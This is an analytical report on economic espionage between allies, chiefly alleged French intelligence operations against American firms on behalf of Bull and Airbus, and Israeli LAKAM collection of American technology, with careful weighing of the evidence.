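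China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "bandit logic" and double standards, and threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law and other measures to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

Ellis's remarks are an unusually direct official acknowledgement that the CIA is interested in companies, but they do not change the rule. American agencies could already take Chinese companies' secrets for the government's use, and in none of these reports does Ellis say that American firms would receive any. An earlier interview comes closer to suggesting that they would. Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) reports that the agency's top priority is China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries.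 Giving them Chinese secrets would be one way to do this, but the agency could also catch Chinese spies or supply information for export controls, both of which the existing policy allows.

### Which company gets the secrets

When Baker was at the National Security Agency in the early 1990s, lawyers answered Turner's question by asking whom the agency would give the information to. Suppose the CIA obtains a foreign radar design and six American companies make radars. If it picks one, the other five will have a legitimate complaint and will take it to their members of Congress. If it gives the design to all six, no American firm gains an advantage over another, but the secret is much more likely to leak, and the leak could expose the source.

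It may not even be clear which of the six are American. Woolsey asked whether an "American corporation" was a company based in New York that manufactured mostly in Canada, or a Canadian one that manufactured mostly in Kentucky. Some Pentagon contractors are foreign-owned, so a design stolen from a European arms maker could end up at an American plant that belongs to the same European group.

Baker would start with the industries that China has singled out, since the government already subsidises some of them for reasons of national security. A company that wanted the intelligence would need security clearances, better cybersecurity and limits on foreign investors, and would have to show that it could win in the market. These conditions would make favouritism harder to hide, but they suit large firms with government experience. Baker expects the first customers to be defence contractors and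 perhaps some makers of dual-use technology.

His proposal would also require spies to work closely with companies, because collectors do not know which secrets matter until a demanding customer tells them. Baker remembers hearing that before the first American war against Iraq, the agencies produced a mass of intelligence on Iraq's leaders and forces but could not tell a general how deep the sand was, which he needed to know because his tanks had to cross it. A chip company would have equally specific questions, so intelligence officers would have to spend time in its laboratories and executive offices.

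There they would learn what a secret is worth, and some might be tempted to sell one. Baker believes this happened in China, where army hacking units came to serve whichever company paid most, and that it helps explain why the leadership moved the work to another ministry. He admits he may be wrong. Officers who resist the temptation may not want the job. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, liked to quote an officer who said he was "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company".

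For allies, the bigger problem is whose secrets the United States would steal. Baker suggests that limiting the help to industries China has targeted might reassure them. But this would restrict only which American companies receive secrets, so the United States could still steal from allied companies in those industries. Semiconductors are one of his examples, and he notes that the best chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and the most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan. An American chip company that could choose what to have stolen might well start there. To reassure its allies, the United States would have to name the countries whose companies it would leave alone.

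An ally that discovered such a theft could retaliate in kind, with better access than an adversary has. Baker and Cohen argue that restraint no longer benefits the United States because China steals anyway and is catching up. Neither point applies to most allies. They have much less technology that American companies lack than China does, and the United States still has a great deal to lose if they start, or resume, stealing from it. A person could accept the whole case for spying on Chinese companies to help American ones and still want to keep the ban for allies.

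### Whether the theft pays

All of this assumes that stolen secrets help the companies that receive them. Some of the best evidence comes from East Germany. In a 2020 paper, the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used surviving records of what informants sent to the East German foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989. They matched the information to industrial sectors and compared it with the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each sector. The gap narrowed more in sectors on which the service had received more information.

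Espionage seems to have helped East German industry, although it was still far behind when the state collapsed. East Germany was also an unusually favourable case for state spying. The state controlled nearly all of industry, so it did not have to choose between private competitors, and Western export controls blocked many of the lawful ways of getting the same technology. An ally can usually buy a licence, form a joint venture or hire engineers, so it gains less by stealing.

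*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed study of the victims' losses. Kao and Tadepalli used court records, press releases and reports of computer intrusions to compile 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from companies, most of them American. The thief delivered the information in 126 cases, and the attempt failed in the other 38. The researchers compared the revenue and research spending of targeted companies, before and after the theft began, with those of other companies in the same industry and year.

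Revenue at the companies that lost secrets fell by roughly 40 percent within five years, relative to their industry. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but more gradually, and the estimate is less precise. If thieves had simply picked companies that were about to decline anyway, the targets of failed thefts should have declined too, but Kao and Tadepalli found no such effect. The difference between successful and failed thefts was statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending.

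A fall of 40 percent is still surprisingly large, especially as more than half of the targets were among the three biggest listed companies in their narrow industry. The financial data come from listed companies, and only about a quarter of those in the sample were targets of failed attempts, so the check rests on a few dozen cases at most. Kao and Tadepalli also acknowledge that weak security may be a sign of bad management, which would make both a successful theft and a later decline more likely. They found no significant differences between the two groups before the thefts. The losses were concentrated among companies that had claimed high damages, which fits the idea that only a few secrets matter a great deal.

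Few of these cases resemble spying between allies. China was the beneficiary in 79 percent of them, and the study's criteria do not require government involvement. In one case, Janice Kuang Capener, who ran operations at an American sprinkler company's Chinese plant, gave the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor. Another case involved a company from an allied country, Japan, but it was attempted industrial espionage. David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded trade secrets before taking a job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, and was arrested before he could deliver them.

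The study also cannot show whether the companies that received the stolen information gained from it. Kao and Tadepalli could identify a listed recipient in only 27 cases, too few for a reliable estimate, so they looked at trade instead. Over ten years, American exports in the targeted industries fell by 40 percent and world exports by 10 percent, but there was no sign that the thefts raised China's share of the market. These results are less certain than those for individual companies, since Chinese exports also grew in industries where the thefts had failed.

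If theft does destroy more business than it transfers, a rival may not mind, because weakening the victim is useful in itself. But an ally should mind, because it depends on its partner's industry for some of its weapons and on its partner's economy to help pay for the common defence.

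## French operations against American and European firms

French intelligence allegedly stole secrets from companies and passed them to Compagnie des Machines Bull, a struggling computer maker owned largely by the French state. Few claims about spying between allies identify the service, the victims and the recipient, and this is the best known of those that do.

### IBM, Texas Instruments and Bull

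According to Time magazine, France's DGSE had recruited spies in the European branches of IBM, Texas Instruments and other American electronics firms, and had passed research and marketing secrets to Bull. The French magazine L'Express was first to report the story, in May 1990, a few days before Time. In *Countering Industrial Espionage in the Post-Cold-War Era*, Senator William Cohen (1992) had the Time article reprinted in the Congressional Record.

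A year later the Wall Street Journal looked for confirmation. Caeley (1991), in *Corporate Targets*, described an official at Texas Instruments' site near Nice who gave French intelligence unusually sensitive technical information. Two American government officials confirmed to Caeley L'Express's earlier report that this information then went to Bull, and one official said the same about material from IBM. The evidence for the handover to Bull is therefore a magazine report and the word of a few unnamed officials from the victims' side.

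Most of the recruits seem to have been French citizens who already worked for the companies. The security director of one American firm told Caeley that French agents regularly visited his French employees, appealed to their patriotism and asked about business plans and research projects. Statewatch's *France*, a short notice from 1993, reports that the DGSE also let graduates defer military service if they took jobs with American high-tech companies.

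Peter Schweizer's book *Friendly Spies* gives the fullest account. *Doubles Jeux* (le Roux de Bretagne, 2019), a master's thesis at Leiden University, retells it. The account dates the recruitment to 1987 and places informants in IBM's management, where they could see bids, financial information and research. It also adds a third victim, the optical fibre maker Corning, which Caeley had mentioned in 1991 only as a probable target for foreign spies in general. The GAO's anonymous Country B, whose profile closely resembles this case, also had agents at three firms, but the GAO described those firms as computer and electronics companies. The claim that Corning was a victim therefore depends on Schweizer, and it is not obvious how Bull would have used Corning's secrets.

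Schweizer's account of the discovery makes a good story but may not be entirely reliable. He writes that a recruit at IBM in Nice posted documents to a French competitor, but the address came off and the parcel went back to the IBM office, where staff opened it. He also writes that a DGSE agent who drank talked about his work to an American friend, who told the CIA's station chief in Paris. L'Express, in a plainer account of what followed, reported that FBI agents confronted the employees when they visited the United States. Some denied everything until the agents told them what they had handed over and where they were due to meet their French contacts. They then confessed, and their employers fired them.

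Time magazine dated the American discovery to late 1989 and reported that a joint FBI and CIA team flew to Paris to tell the French government. None of these accounts mentions a prosecution, so apparently no court tested the evidence.

French officials acknowledged the operation mostly in private. According to le Roux de Bretagne, the DGSE denied it for two weeks and then admitted it to the CIA. Doyle (1993) reported in *French spies shop for trade secrets* that French officials later said the heads of the two agencies had met in January 1990 and agreed to stop spying on each other's secrets. The closest thing to a public admission is a French embassy press release of June 1993, printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Economic Intelligence* (1994). The embassy complained that the press was reviving "an old intelligence case that was resolved some years ago with American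 officials", but named neither the DGSE nor Bull. John Nolan, a security consultant, asserts in *French Espionage* that France has publicly acknowledged spying on IBM and Texas Instruments for Bull, but he gives no source.

People often cite Pierre Marion, the former head of the service, as a witness in this case. He admitted on the American network NBC in 1991 that France spied for its companies, according to *Décès de Pierre Marion, premier directeur de la DGSE* (Guisnel, 2010), but he had lost his job in November 1982, about five years before the reported recruitment. Claude Silberzahn, who became head in 1989, confirmed only the general practice.

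The recruitment is therefore fairly well supported, and two former chiefs have confirmed the practice of passing secrets to French firms. The claim that Bull received IBM's secrets is still anonymous. It is probably true, since Bull was the obvious French customer for an American computer company's secrets. But Bull repeatedly denied any involvement in spying on IBM, and nobody has produced a stolen document from its files.

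### The 21-page collection plan

In April 1993 American newspapers obtained a list of what French intelligence wanted. The earliest detailed account is The Seattle Times' *Boeing Called A Target Of French Spy Effort* (1993), published on 18 April. The 21-page list named 49 companies, 24 financial institutions and six US government agencies, and each item had a priority from one to three. It was unsigned and undated, was stamped "Defense Confidential", and seemed to come from mid-1989 or 1990.

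| Sector | American targets | Information wanted | French or European competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Boeing, McDonnell Douglas | Research, test results, production engineering, sales strategy | Airbus |
| Helicopters | Bell, Sikorsky, Boeing | The V-22 Osprey; Bell's and Sikorsky's plans with the British firm Westland | French helicopter makers |
| Rockets | General Dynamics, Rockwell, Morton Thiokol | Propellants and guidance systems | Arianespace |
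| Sensors and guidance | Hughes, TRW, Lockheed and others | Optical and infrared sensors for missiles and satellites | Aérospatiale, Alcatel-Thomson |
| Finance | Citibank, Chase Manhattan, Goldman Sachs and others | Investment plans in Europe, and the lawyers and consultants involved | None named |
| Government | Trade negotiators, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and others | Negotiating instructions; for most agencies the list did not specify | None |

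The priorities followed French commercial interests quite closely. In the space entries, which Nolan reproduces, General Dynamics' launchers have top priority, with a remark that they compete with the European rocket Ariane. Boeing's work on the space station is rated only three, but its airliners are rated one, and the list of information wanted about them begins with sales activity and production capacity.

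Some of the list is ordinary economic intelligence, such as the other side's instructions in trade talks, which a government would use itself. The French considered these instructions useful even after the meetings. Boeing's test results, however, would have been most useful to Airbus. The list did not name the recipients, but an American official told The Seattle Times that the unit believed to have written it was known to collect intelligence for French companies.

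France first responded that nothing in the document showed that French government offices had released it. Within two weeks a French spokesperson was calling the facts "out of date", according to Doyle's *Business spy war erupts between US and France*, and the embassy used the same phrase in June. This response more or less conceded that the document was genuine. At the Senate hearing in August, the chairman, Dennis DeConcini, said that the list had been confirmed as coming from French intelligence, but he did not say who had confirmed it. In April, Hughes's chairman had said that the documents still had to be verified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Cancels Plans to Participate in Air Show*.

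French officials focused on the leak, telling The Christian Science Monitor (*French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage*) that it came days before the US Army was to choose between a Franco-German training helicopter and one from Bell, and that the CIA needed new enemies to protect its budget. Both points may explain why someone leaked the list, but they have no bearing on whether it was genuine.

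The estimated date is too vague to show whether the list was really obsolete. If it was written in mid-1989, before the January 1990 agreement, it would fit the French reply. A list from later in 1990 would mean that the service was planning to break a promise it had just made.

The wish list also does not prove that any theft took place. At least 12 of the 49 companies told The Seattle Times they suspected French spying. Boeing's vice president, John Hayden, told the senators he did not know "whether we are chasing an illusion", because the briefings his company got from American agencies repeated the same few stories. Vincent Cannistraro, a retired CIA official, thought trade publications contained almost everything the DGSE was looking for in the United States. The Seattle Times judged that most of it would have required covert work, and the list supports that judgment by including items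 such as unpublished test results.

### The Osprey and a conviction in California

The French reply was false if one reported operation took place. In late April 1993, American intelligence sources told Doyle that the FBI had caught two French officials trying to steal classified information on the V-22 Osprey, and that France had recalled them within the previous nine weeks. The Osprey, which the list gave top priority, was an experimental aircraft that could take off like a helicopter, then tilt its rotors forward and fly like a plane.

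Doyle wrote in his first article only that the two men "are believed to have been snooping" on the manufacturers. In his second, on 10 May, he wrote that they had been working undercover at Bell in Fort Worth and that their capture had ended the 1990 agreement, but he cited no new source for the added detail. Neither article gives a name. The embassy replied in June that the FBI had confirmed that no investigation of French officials or citizens was under way, which would also be true if the case had already ended with the two men flying home. The story fits the list well, but it is an anonymous claim.

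Marc Goldberg, a French engineer, was prosecuted for stealing software from Renaissance Software, a company of about twenty people in Palo Alto that wrote risk-management programs for banks. He resigned from the company in June 1990 and began coming to the office at odd hours, so his employers set the computers to record what he did. On Sunday, 8 July, he copied the company's source code, and that night police arrested him at San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to Paris. He pleaded guilty to two felony counts. The court suspended a one-year jail sentence and ordered 1,000 hours of community service.

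Nolan, whose firm sells counterintelligence training, presents this as a state operation. Goldberg had come to the United States under a French foreign ministry programme, as an alternative to military service. The French government paid him throughout, and he had to send home monthly reports on his employer. He had previously worked for an American subsidiary of Thomson, an electronics group in which the French state held 60 percent. French diplomats also tried to get the charges dropped.

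This suggests that the French state may have been involved, and it shows that the state had a way to place young engineers in American firms, much as Statewatch describes. But consulates often help citizens who have been arrested, and an obligation to write reports is very different from an order to steal source code. A consulate spokeswoman said the French government had nothing to do with the incident. The guilty plea proves the theft but does not establish whether anyone sent him.

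### Hotel rooms, aircraft seats and a Korean train

Several other stories about French espionage are better known than the Goldberg case but have much less evidence behind them. Time reported in 1990 that a DGSE unit called Service 7 carried out an estimated ten to fifteen break-ins a day at large Paris hotels to copy guests' documents. The magazine attributed its account of the unit to unnamed American officials. Two years later Senator Cohen told the Senate that "other accounts" gave this figure, and then put the Time article into the record, which made a single estimate look like two.

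Two similar anecdotes may describe the same incident. In Time, an American executive in Paris sees a French businessman holding a copy of the executive's memo with his handwritten notes on it. In Caeley's article, an Air France official has read an American sales team's secret document. Jottings on the copy identify it as the team leader's, which a hotel maid had taken to French intelligence. Whether or not these were separate incidents, some hotel searches probably took place. Richard Blay, Boeing's security director, told the Senate committee under his own name that he knew of briefcases compromised in French hotels.

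There is no comparable evidence for the story that France hid microphones in the first-class seats of Air France planes. The earliest source appears to be a Newsweek article from September 1991. *France and economic intelligence*, a history on the website of the Spanish security company Tarlogic, cites that article for the claim that microphones were installed in the 1970s. Senator Cohen repeated the story in June 1992 and attributed it to "other accounts", but neither of the articles he put into the record mentions it. In May 1993 Doyle described warnings to business travellers about "possible" bugs in first class and on Concorde. None of these versions includes a device, a recording or a named witness. The story is a rumour, which people found easy to believe because Air France belonged to the state and Marion had spent most of his career there.

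The claim that French intelligence listened to the test flights of Boeing's 747-400 comes from *Friendly Spies*. Blay had read the book and asked American intelligence agencies whether the story was true, and they said they were not sure. Three years later Karacs stated it as fact and added that the data had gone to Airbus.

In 1993 the Franco-British company GEC-Alsthom beat the German firm Siemens to the contract for South Korea's high-speed railway. Karacs reported that the Germans thought their bid far more competitive, and speculated that the DGSE might have helped. According to Tarlogic, the German side filed charges that year over the interception of phone calls and faxes from its Seoul offices, and the DGSE learned how Siemens had calculated its costs. Tarlogic's source is the European Parliament's 2001 report on Echelon, the American-led interception system. That report listed the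 case among others that officials or the press had already described, without investigating it, so the claim still rests on press accounts. Even if the interception happened, GEC-Alsthom could have won with a lower price or a better loan.

### Complaints from Germany and Britain

In January 2011, the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten published a leaked American embassy cable. It quotes Berry Smutny, head of the German satellite maker OHB, as calling France "the evil empire" of technology theft and saying that Germany knew it. According to the cable, French espionage did more damage to the German economy as a whole than Chinese or Russian espionage.

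The cable is good evidence of what American diplomats heard, but it does little to establish that France was spying, because Smutny was competing with partly French companies for satellite contracts and the quotation describes no incident. OHB removed him that same month over another cable, in which he appeared to call Europe's Galileo navigation project a stupid idea. He denied saying this.

British grievances are harder to find. The 1993 list covered Westland, but only the plans Bell and Sikorsky were making with it, so the British company's secrets were at risk through its American partners. Britain and Germany were also said to be spying themselves. A former head of a European intelligence agency told Doyle that Germany, Britain and Sweden had the most effective commercial spies, because they were rarely caught.

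### What became of Bull

If the DGSE was trying to rescue Bull, it failed. The company lost billions of francs every year from 1990 to 1993, and the state had to put in more capital. In 1992 IBM bought a stake of almost 6 percent and agreed to share its processor technology, which gave Bull legal access to some of what the DGSE had allegedly tried to steal. The government sold most of its shares during the 1990s. The French IT group Atos took over the company in 2014, and in 2025 the state agreed to buy back the supercomputer business.

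Bull might have done even worse without the stolen material, and no public evidence shows how much it received or used. Some of it may have been false. According to le Roux de Bretagne, IBM sent made-up information from New York to its Paris office to mislead the listeners. Robert Courtney, a former IBM security official, told Time that he advised clients to cable a fake price increase to Europe and see whether a local rival raised its prices to match.

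Most of the successes credited to French intelligence involve immediately useful information. According to Tarlogic, France sold 40 Mirage fighters to India in the early 1980s because a source in the Indian prime minister's office revealed the American offer. Marion claimed that a leak from the Federal Reserve let France's central bank make millions by selling dollars before a devaluation. The formal devaluations of the dollar were in 1971 and 1973, long before he ran the service, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him. Neither story is well documented, but a rival's price is plausibly easier to exploit than its technology, because a company several years behind in computers needs engineers, factories and customers as well as documents.

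### After 2000

French companies seem to have thought that the intelligence services had stopped helping them. After the attacks of September 2001 the services concentrated on terrorism, and Tarlogic reports that businesses found the DGSE too slow to be useful. The DGSE failed to foresee the 2006 bid for Arcelor by Mittal, an Indian-owned steel group. But it kept an economic security branch, with liaison officers who advise large French companies. Officials from the foreign, defence and economy ministries also work together on arms contracts in an "operating room". Such support may involve stolen secrets, or only political advice and warnings about foreign spies.

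The best evidence of French spying on friendly countries in this period concerns a piece of spyware whose known targets were mainly Iranian nuclear bodies and European and African institutions, rather than companies. Canada's signals intelligence agency found the spyware, which it called Babar, in 2009, and in 2011 it concluded with "moderate certainty" that a French intelligence agency was behind it. Bernard Barbier, a former technical director of the DGSE, appeared to confirm this in a 2016 talk to engineering students, in which he described a French operation whose targets included Canada and Spain.

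French law includes economic interests among the purposes of intelligence collection. The intelligence act of July 2015 allows the services to use techniques such as interception to collect information for the "defence and promotion" of listed interests, the third of which is France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests". Defence could mean catching foreign spies in French laboratories, but promotion suggests something more active. A second act, passed that November, applied the same purposes to the surveillance of international communications.

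The list of purposes has no equivalent of the American ban on spying to give companies an advantage. A French service could therefore lawfully intercept an allied company's messages in France's economic interest, and the list does not settle whether a French competitor may read them. In 2018 the French parliament's intelligence committee devoted its annual report to economic intelligence but restricted access to the report. No published case from these years links a French service and an allied victim to a named French company, as the accusations about Bull did.

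## Israeli collection of American technology

Israel often wanted technology that other countries would not sell it. France, its main arms supplier until then, cut off deliveries after the 1967 war, and the United States also refused some requests. *Israel Uses Special Relationship to Get Secrets* (Babcock, 1986) reports that Israel failed in the early 1970s to get American approval for tanker aircraft and for computers that could simulate nuclear tests, but obtained both anyway. It bought old surplus Boeing 707s and converted them into tankers, and it ordered the computer piece by piece, by catalogue number, to avoid notice. A veteran FBI counterintelligence official told Babcock that when the Israelis went over the line, "it's because they think it's survival".

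Much of the Israeli record involves evading export controls, for example by buying a computer in parts, rather than stealing secrets. In several cases the company was happy to sell and only the American government objected, whereas in the French cases the objection usually came from a company that did not want a competitor to have its plans. MERIP's *Exporting Nuclear Triggers* (1987), an article in a magazine critical of Israeli policy, reports that General Shlomo Inbar once boasted at the Pentagon that Israel would steal certain technologies if the United States did not release them. He later became Israel's military attaché in Washington.

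### LAKAM

According to Clarke's critical academic survey, *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (1998), the Israeli defence ministry set up a unit in 1960 to collect foreign science and technology. It grew into LAKAM, the Scientific Liaison Bureau, which was separate from Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. The bureau posted officers abroad as science attachés, which gave them a good reason to visit laboratories and question engineers. It also used private companies, which could order equipment without revealing who wanted it.

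Rafi Eitan took over the bureau in 1981. He had led the Mossad operation that captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and he was advising the prime minister on terrorism.

The CIA seems to have known little about LAKAM. In 1979 it wrote a 47-page study of the Israeli services that does not mention LAKAM, as Richelson (2012) points out in *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case*. The study became public after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and found a copy. It was genuine, although the Israeli prime minister's spokesman called it a "cheap invention", according to an account published by the Center for Online Judaic Studies.

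Clarke cites this study for his claim that LAKAM gave top priority to scientific intelligence in the United States. But McConnell (1986) reports in *The Israeli Account* that the CIA ranked secret American policies and decisions second among the targets of Israeli intelligence as a whole. The Pentagon's profile of Israel, which the Pentagon disowned and the Senate Intelligence Committee printed in 1996, ranked scientific intelligence third, after the Arab states and those American policies. One would expect this order if Israel was more concerned about another war than about its exports.

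### Jonathan Pollard

LAKAM's most famous agent, Jonathan Pollard, stole from the US government rather than from companies. He was an analyst at the US Navy's Anti-Terrorist Alert Center. In May 1984 he offered his services to Aviem Sella, an Israeli air force officer, and LAKAM soon gave him a regular handler, Joseph Yagur, the science counsellor at the Israeli consulate in New York. Over the next year and a half, Pollard delivered more than 800 documents in suitcases, along with about 1,500 daily intelligence summaries. American agents arrested him on 21 November 1985, after he tried to take refuge in the Israeli embassy in Washington.

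Much of what Pollard passed to the Israelis was technical, but it was mostly about other countries' technology. Richelson lists Libyan and Tunisian air defences, Iraqi and Syrian chemical weapons plants, the Soviet MiG-29 fighter and Pakistan's nuclear programme. The CIA's damage assessment, *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), found that the Israelis "never expressed interest in US military activities, plans, capabilities, or equipment". They did ask at least twice for one American technical secret, a National Security Agency manual on radio signals, which helped them listen to a link between Moscow and the Soviet advisers in Damascus.

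Some of the assessment depends on the account of Pollard, who was unreliable. He once said he was late for an interview because he had spent the weekend rescuing his wife from the Irish Republican Army. He also described a meeting at which Eitan asked for damaging material on Israeli politicians and the names of the "rats" in Israel, apparently meaning Israelis who informed for the Americans, while Yagur stood behind Pollard and shook his head. But the documents Pollard delivered fit the finding about what Israel wanted, because they were useful for bombing a headquarters or avoiding a missile and had little value to a manufacturer seeking a product to copy.

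Pollard pleaded guilty in June 1986 under an agreement that was supposed to spare him a life sentence, but a judge gave him one the following March. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA*, an article on the declassified assessment, reports that the CIA attributed the sentence to the gravity of the offence and to an unauthorised interview he gave in breach of the agreement. He left prison on parole in 2015.

### Three officers at a camera factory

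Recon/Optical, a company near Chicago, had a contract worth about $20 million to build an airborne spy camera for Israel. Three Israeli air force officers worked inside the plant for more than a year to monitor progress. In 1986, after a dispute over costs, Recon stopped work and told the officers to leave. Security guards stopped them as they carried out 14 boxes of documents. According to a 1992 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in JTA's *Arrow Project Manager Suspended Amid Charges of Bribery, Espionage*, the boxes held papers in Hebrew describing plans to steal Recon's technology. Clarke adds that the officers had been passing documents to an Israeli competitor, El-Op, for at least a year.

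This case is the closest Israeli parallel to the claim that French intelligence supplied Bull. It involves a government collector, a named victim and a named company that received the material. The physical evidence is stronger than anything published about Bull, because guards caught the officers with the boxes. But the officers represented the customer and were presumably entitled to some of the documents. Outsiders cannot check how far they exceeded their rights, because the dispute ended in private.

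Recon sued. An Israeli embassy spokesman called the matter "only an argument between a supplier and an orderer", according to JTA's *Israeli Official Denies Israel Tried to Gain Secret Technological Information*, and American officials investigating it said they had no evidence that Israel had broken federal law. The suit reached a federal appeals court in 1987 as a dispute over money, and the court, in an opinion by Judge Winter, refused to stop Israel from drawing $21.5 million on a letter of credit while the two sides went to arbitration.

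Clarke writes that the arbitrators ordered Israel to pay $3 million for "perfidious" acts. The GAO told Congress in 1992 that the parties had settled in 1991 and that the settlement records were sealed. Both accounts may be right, since JTA describes an agreement that followed arbitration. Recon's president, William Evans, said in 1992 that the dispute had been purely commercial and that nobody had stolen anything. He may have meant it, but Recon had recently signed the sealed settlement and was not in a good position to say otherwise.

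The Israeli newspaper Ma'ariv blamed a foolish act by one officer, Major Moti Harkabi, whom the air force commander reprimanded and removed from his post. That makes it hard to claim that nothing improper happened, but it does not explain why El-Op had Recon's plans, if it did.

Clarke believes that Recon's optics "apparently" provided critical parts of Ofek-3, Israel's first durable reconnaissance satellite. If so, the same documents served both a company and the armed forces. Israel's arms makers had close ties to the state, and its army was an obvious customer for whatever they learned, so the spying may not have been clearly for one or the other.

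### Krytrons and Arnon Milchan

A krytron is a very fast electronic switch that can trigger a nuclear warhead but is also used in photocopiers. In May 1985 a federal grand jury indicted Richard Smyth, a California engineer, for shipping 810 krytrons to Israel without a licence. Smyth consulted for the US Air Force and had a high-level security clearance. The exports first came to light because of a burglary at his company, Milco, in the late 1970s. According to a business associate quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Indicted in Export Case Described as Brilliant*, Smyth himself called the police and warned the Air Force that security might have been breached.

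Smyth fled before his trial and lived in hiding until Spanish police arrested him in 2001. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Sentenced in Nuclear Trigger Case* reported that he pleaded guilty to violating the Arms Export Control Act and making a false statement about a shipment, and received 40 months in prison.

Smyth was linked to the Israeli state through Arnon Milchan, an Israeli businessman and Hollywood producer whose companies he worked for. MERIP also found the names of several Israeli intelligence operatives in Smyth's address book, all stationed at the Israeli defence purchasing mission in New York. In 2013 Milchan said on Israeli television that he had worked for Israeli intelligence. This makes it more likely that the Israeli state ordered the krytrons, although Smyth's guilty plea did not settle that question. Israel denied that the krytrons were for nuclear weapons and returned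 the unused ones.

"Smuggling" would be a more accurate term for the affair than Clarke's "espionage", because Smyth was selling a component and the crime was shipping it without permission. No Israeli company was hoping to win customers with these switches, so the motive was clearly not commercial.

### The missing uranium

During the 1960s, about 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium went missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). Many CIA officials believed Israel had taken it for its first bombs. Carl Duckett, a former deputy director of the agency, said this was the clear consensus there. NUMEC's head, Zalman Shapiro, had close ties to Israel, and Eitan was due to visit the plant while he was a Mossad officer. Babcock reports that he was listed for the trip as a defence ministry chemist.

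The innocent explanation is that the plant lost the uranium in its pipes, filters and waste, as such plants do, and kept records too poor to show where it had gone. Shapiro always denied a diversion, and prosecutors never brought charges. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it had found no specific evidence of a diversion but could not rule one out.

McConnell reports that the CIA secretly tested air, soil and water around Israel's reactor at Dimona and apparently found traces of enriched uranium. This would be evidence that Israel had the material. The claim that it came from Apollo is inferred from the missing stock and Shapiro's connections, and reasonable people could disagree about it. Even a proven theft would be weak evidence of commercial espionage, because Israel would have taken fuel rather than a design.

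### A buyer with a desk in the factory

Israel's purchasing mission in New York appears in most of these accounts. Clarke describes a staff of about 200, led by military officers and defence officials, that placed orders with American firms, obtained export licences and kept liaison officers at many defence plants. When other countries bought arms with American aid, Washington paid the supplier, but Israel's mission paid the companies itself and the US Treasury reimbursed it, so American officials saw less of its activities. When the Justice Department wanted to act against some of the staff over illegal technology purchases, Israel asked for limited diplomatic immunity for most of the mission's professionals, and the State Department granted it in 1988.

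Clarke collects several smaller cases, most of them from the 1980s:

| Technology | What allegedly happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter | Israelis awaiting delivery of the aircraft took classified blueprints out of the General Dynamics plant in Texas | The Israelis got a separate facility outside the plant |
| Chrome plating for tank gun barrels | NAPCO, a Connecticut company, exported the process illegally with the help of Israeli agents | NAPCO pleaded guilty and paid a $750,000 fine; prosecutors charged no Israelis |
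| Cluster bombs | Israeli agents allegedly plotted to export the technology after President Reagan banned sales to Israel in 1982 | The State Department persuaded the Justice Department not to prosecute |
| Drones | Israel improperly acquired American technology, which helped an Israeli company to underbid American ones | A federal indictment in 1993 |

Only the drone case has an obvious commercial victim, and the evidence for it is an indictment, which does not establish guilt. The F-16 story comes from an interview with an unnamed defence official. The NAPCO case is the best documented of the four, and it again involved a willing American seller.

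The disowned Pentagon profile describes a more striking incident, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to the profile, an American contractor hosted Israeli visitors during field tests of a radar, and a piece of test equipment disappeared. Two years later, a request to repair it arrived from Israel. The profile does not name the contractor.

A lot of technology also reached Israel lawfully. MERIP's *US Military Contractors in Israel* (1987) reports that American companies had a large share of the production of the Lavi fighter. Moshe Arens, a former defence minister, called the project the first time the United States had helped develop such technology outside its borders. Two Israeli officers quoted in the same article thought work on an earlier project, the Merkava tank, had improved the country's arms companies and would open export markets for most of them. Because so much technology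 arrived by contract, it is difficult to say how much the theft added.

Judging by these cases, Country A in the GAO's 1996 testimony is almost certainly Israel. The government employee who sold it military documents sounds like Pollard, and the gun-tube thefts concern the same kind of technology as the NAPCO case. In another example, which sounds like Recon, agents allegedly stole plans for a reconnaissance system from an American company and gave them to a defence contractor. This overlap makes the testimony less useful as evidence, because at least two of its eight examples are well-known cases from the 1980s with the names removed, and adding the GAO's list to the named cases counts some of them twice. The other examples are vaguer, and nearly all concern weapons, including missile telemetry, avionics and a finish for re-entry vehicles.

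### What Israel says

After Pollard's guilty plea, the Israeli embassy called the affair "an unauthorized deviation" from a clear policy of not spying in the United States. Eitan accepted responsibility and resigned, and the government shut LAKAM down. Israel has since maintained that it does not spy on the United States. In 2004 its ambassador in Washington, Daniel Ayalon, said so "very authoritatively, very categorically", in a newspaper report that The Shalom Center reproduced as *Neo-Cons, AIPAC, Israel, & Alleged Spying*.

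The evidence weighs against the claim that the operation was unauthorised. LAKAM belonged to the defence ministry, and its head was running Pollard. According to Richelson, a CIA analyst who reviewed an Israeli book on the case thought its main achievement was to refute the claim of a rogue mission. In 1998, while trying to get Pollard released, the Israeli government acknowledged that he had been LAKAM's agent. Ministers may not have known where the documents were coming from, but if so, they must have shown very little interest in finding out.

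It is harder to judge whether the spying stopped. In 1996 the CIA still counted Israel among the extensive collectors of American economic secrets. Clarke, relying on the trade press, names Malmab, a newer security unit in the defence ministry, among the bodies that continued the work. A secret American budget for 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden, listed Israel with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba as a priority target for counterintelligence. In another leaked document, from 2008, a National Security Agency official described the Israelis as excellent partners who also spied on the United States to learn its positions on the Middle East. The higher threat rating that American newspapers reported in 2026 concerned much the same kind of spying.

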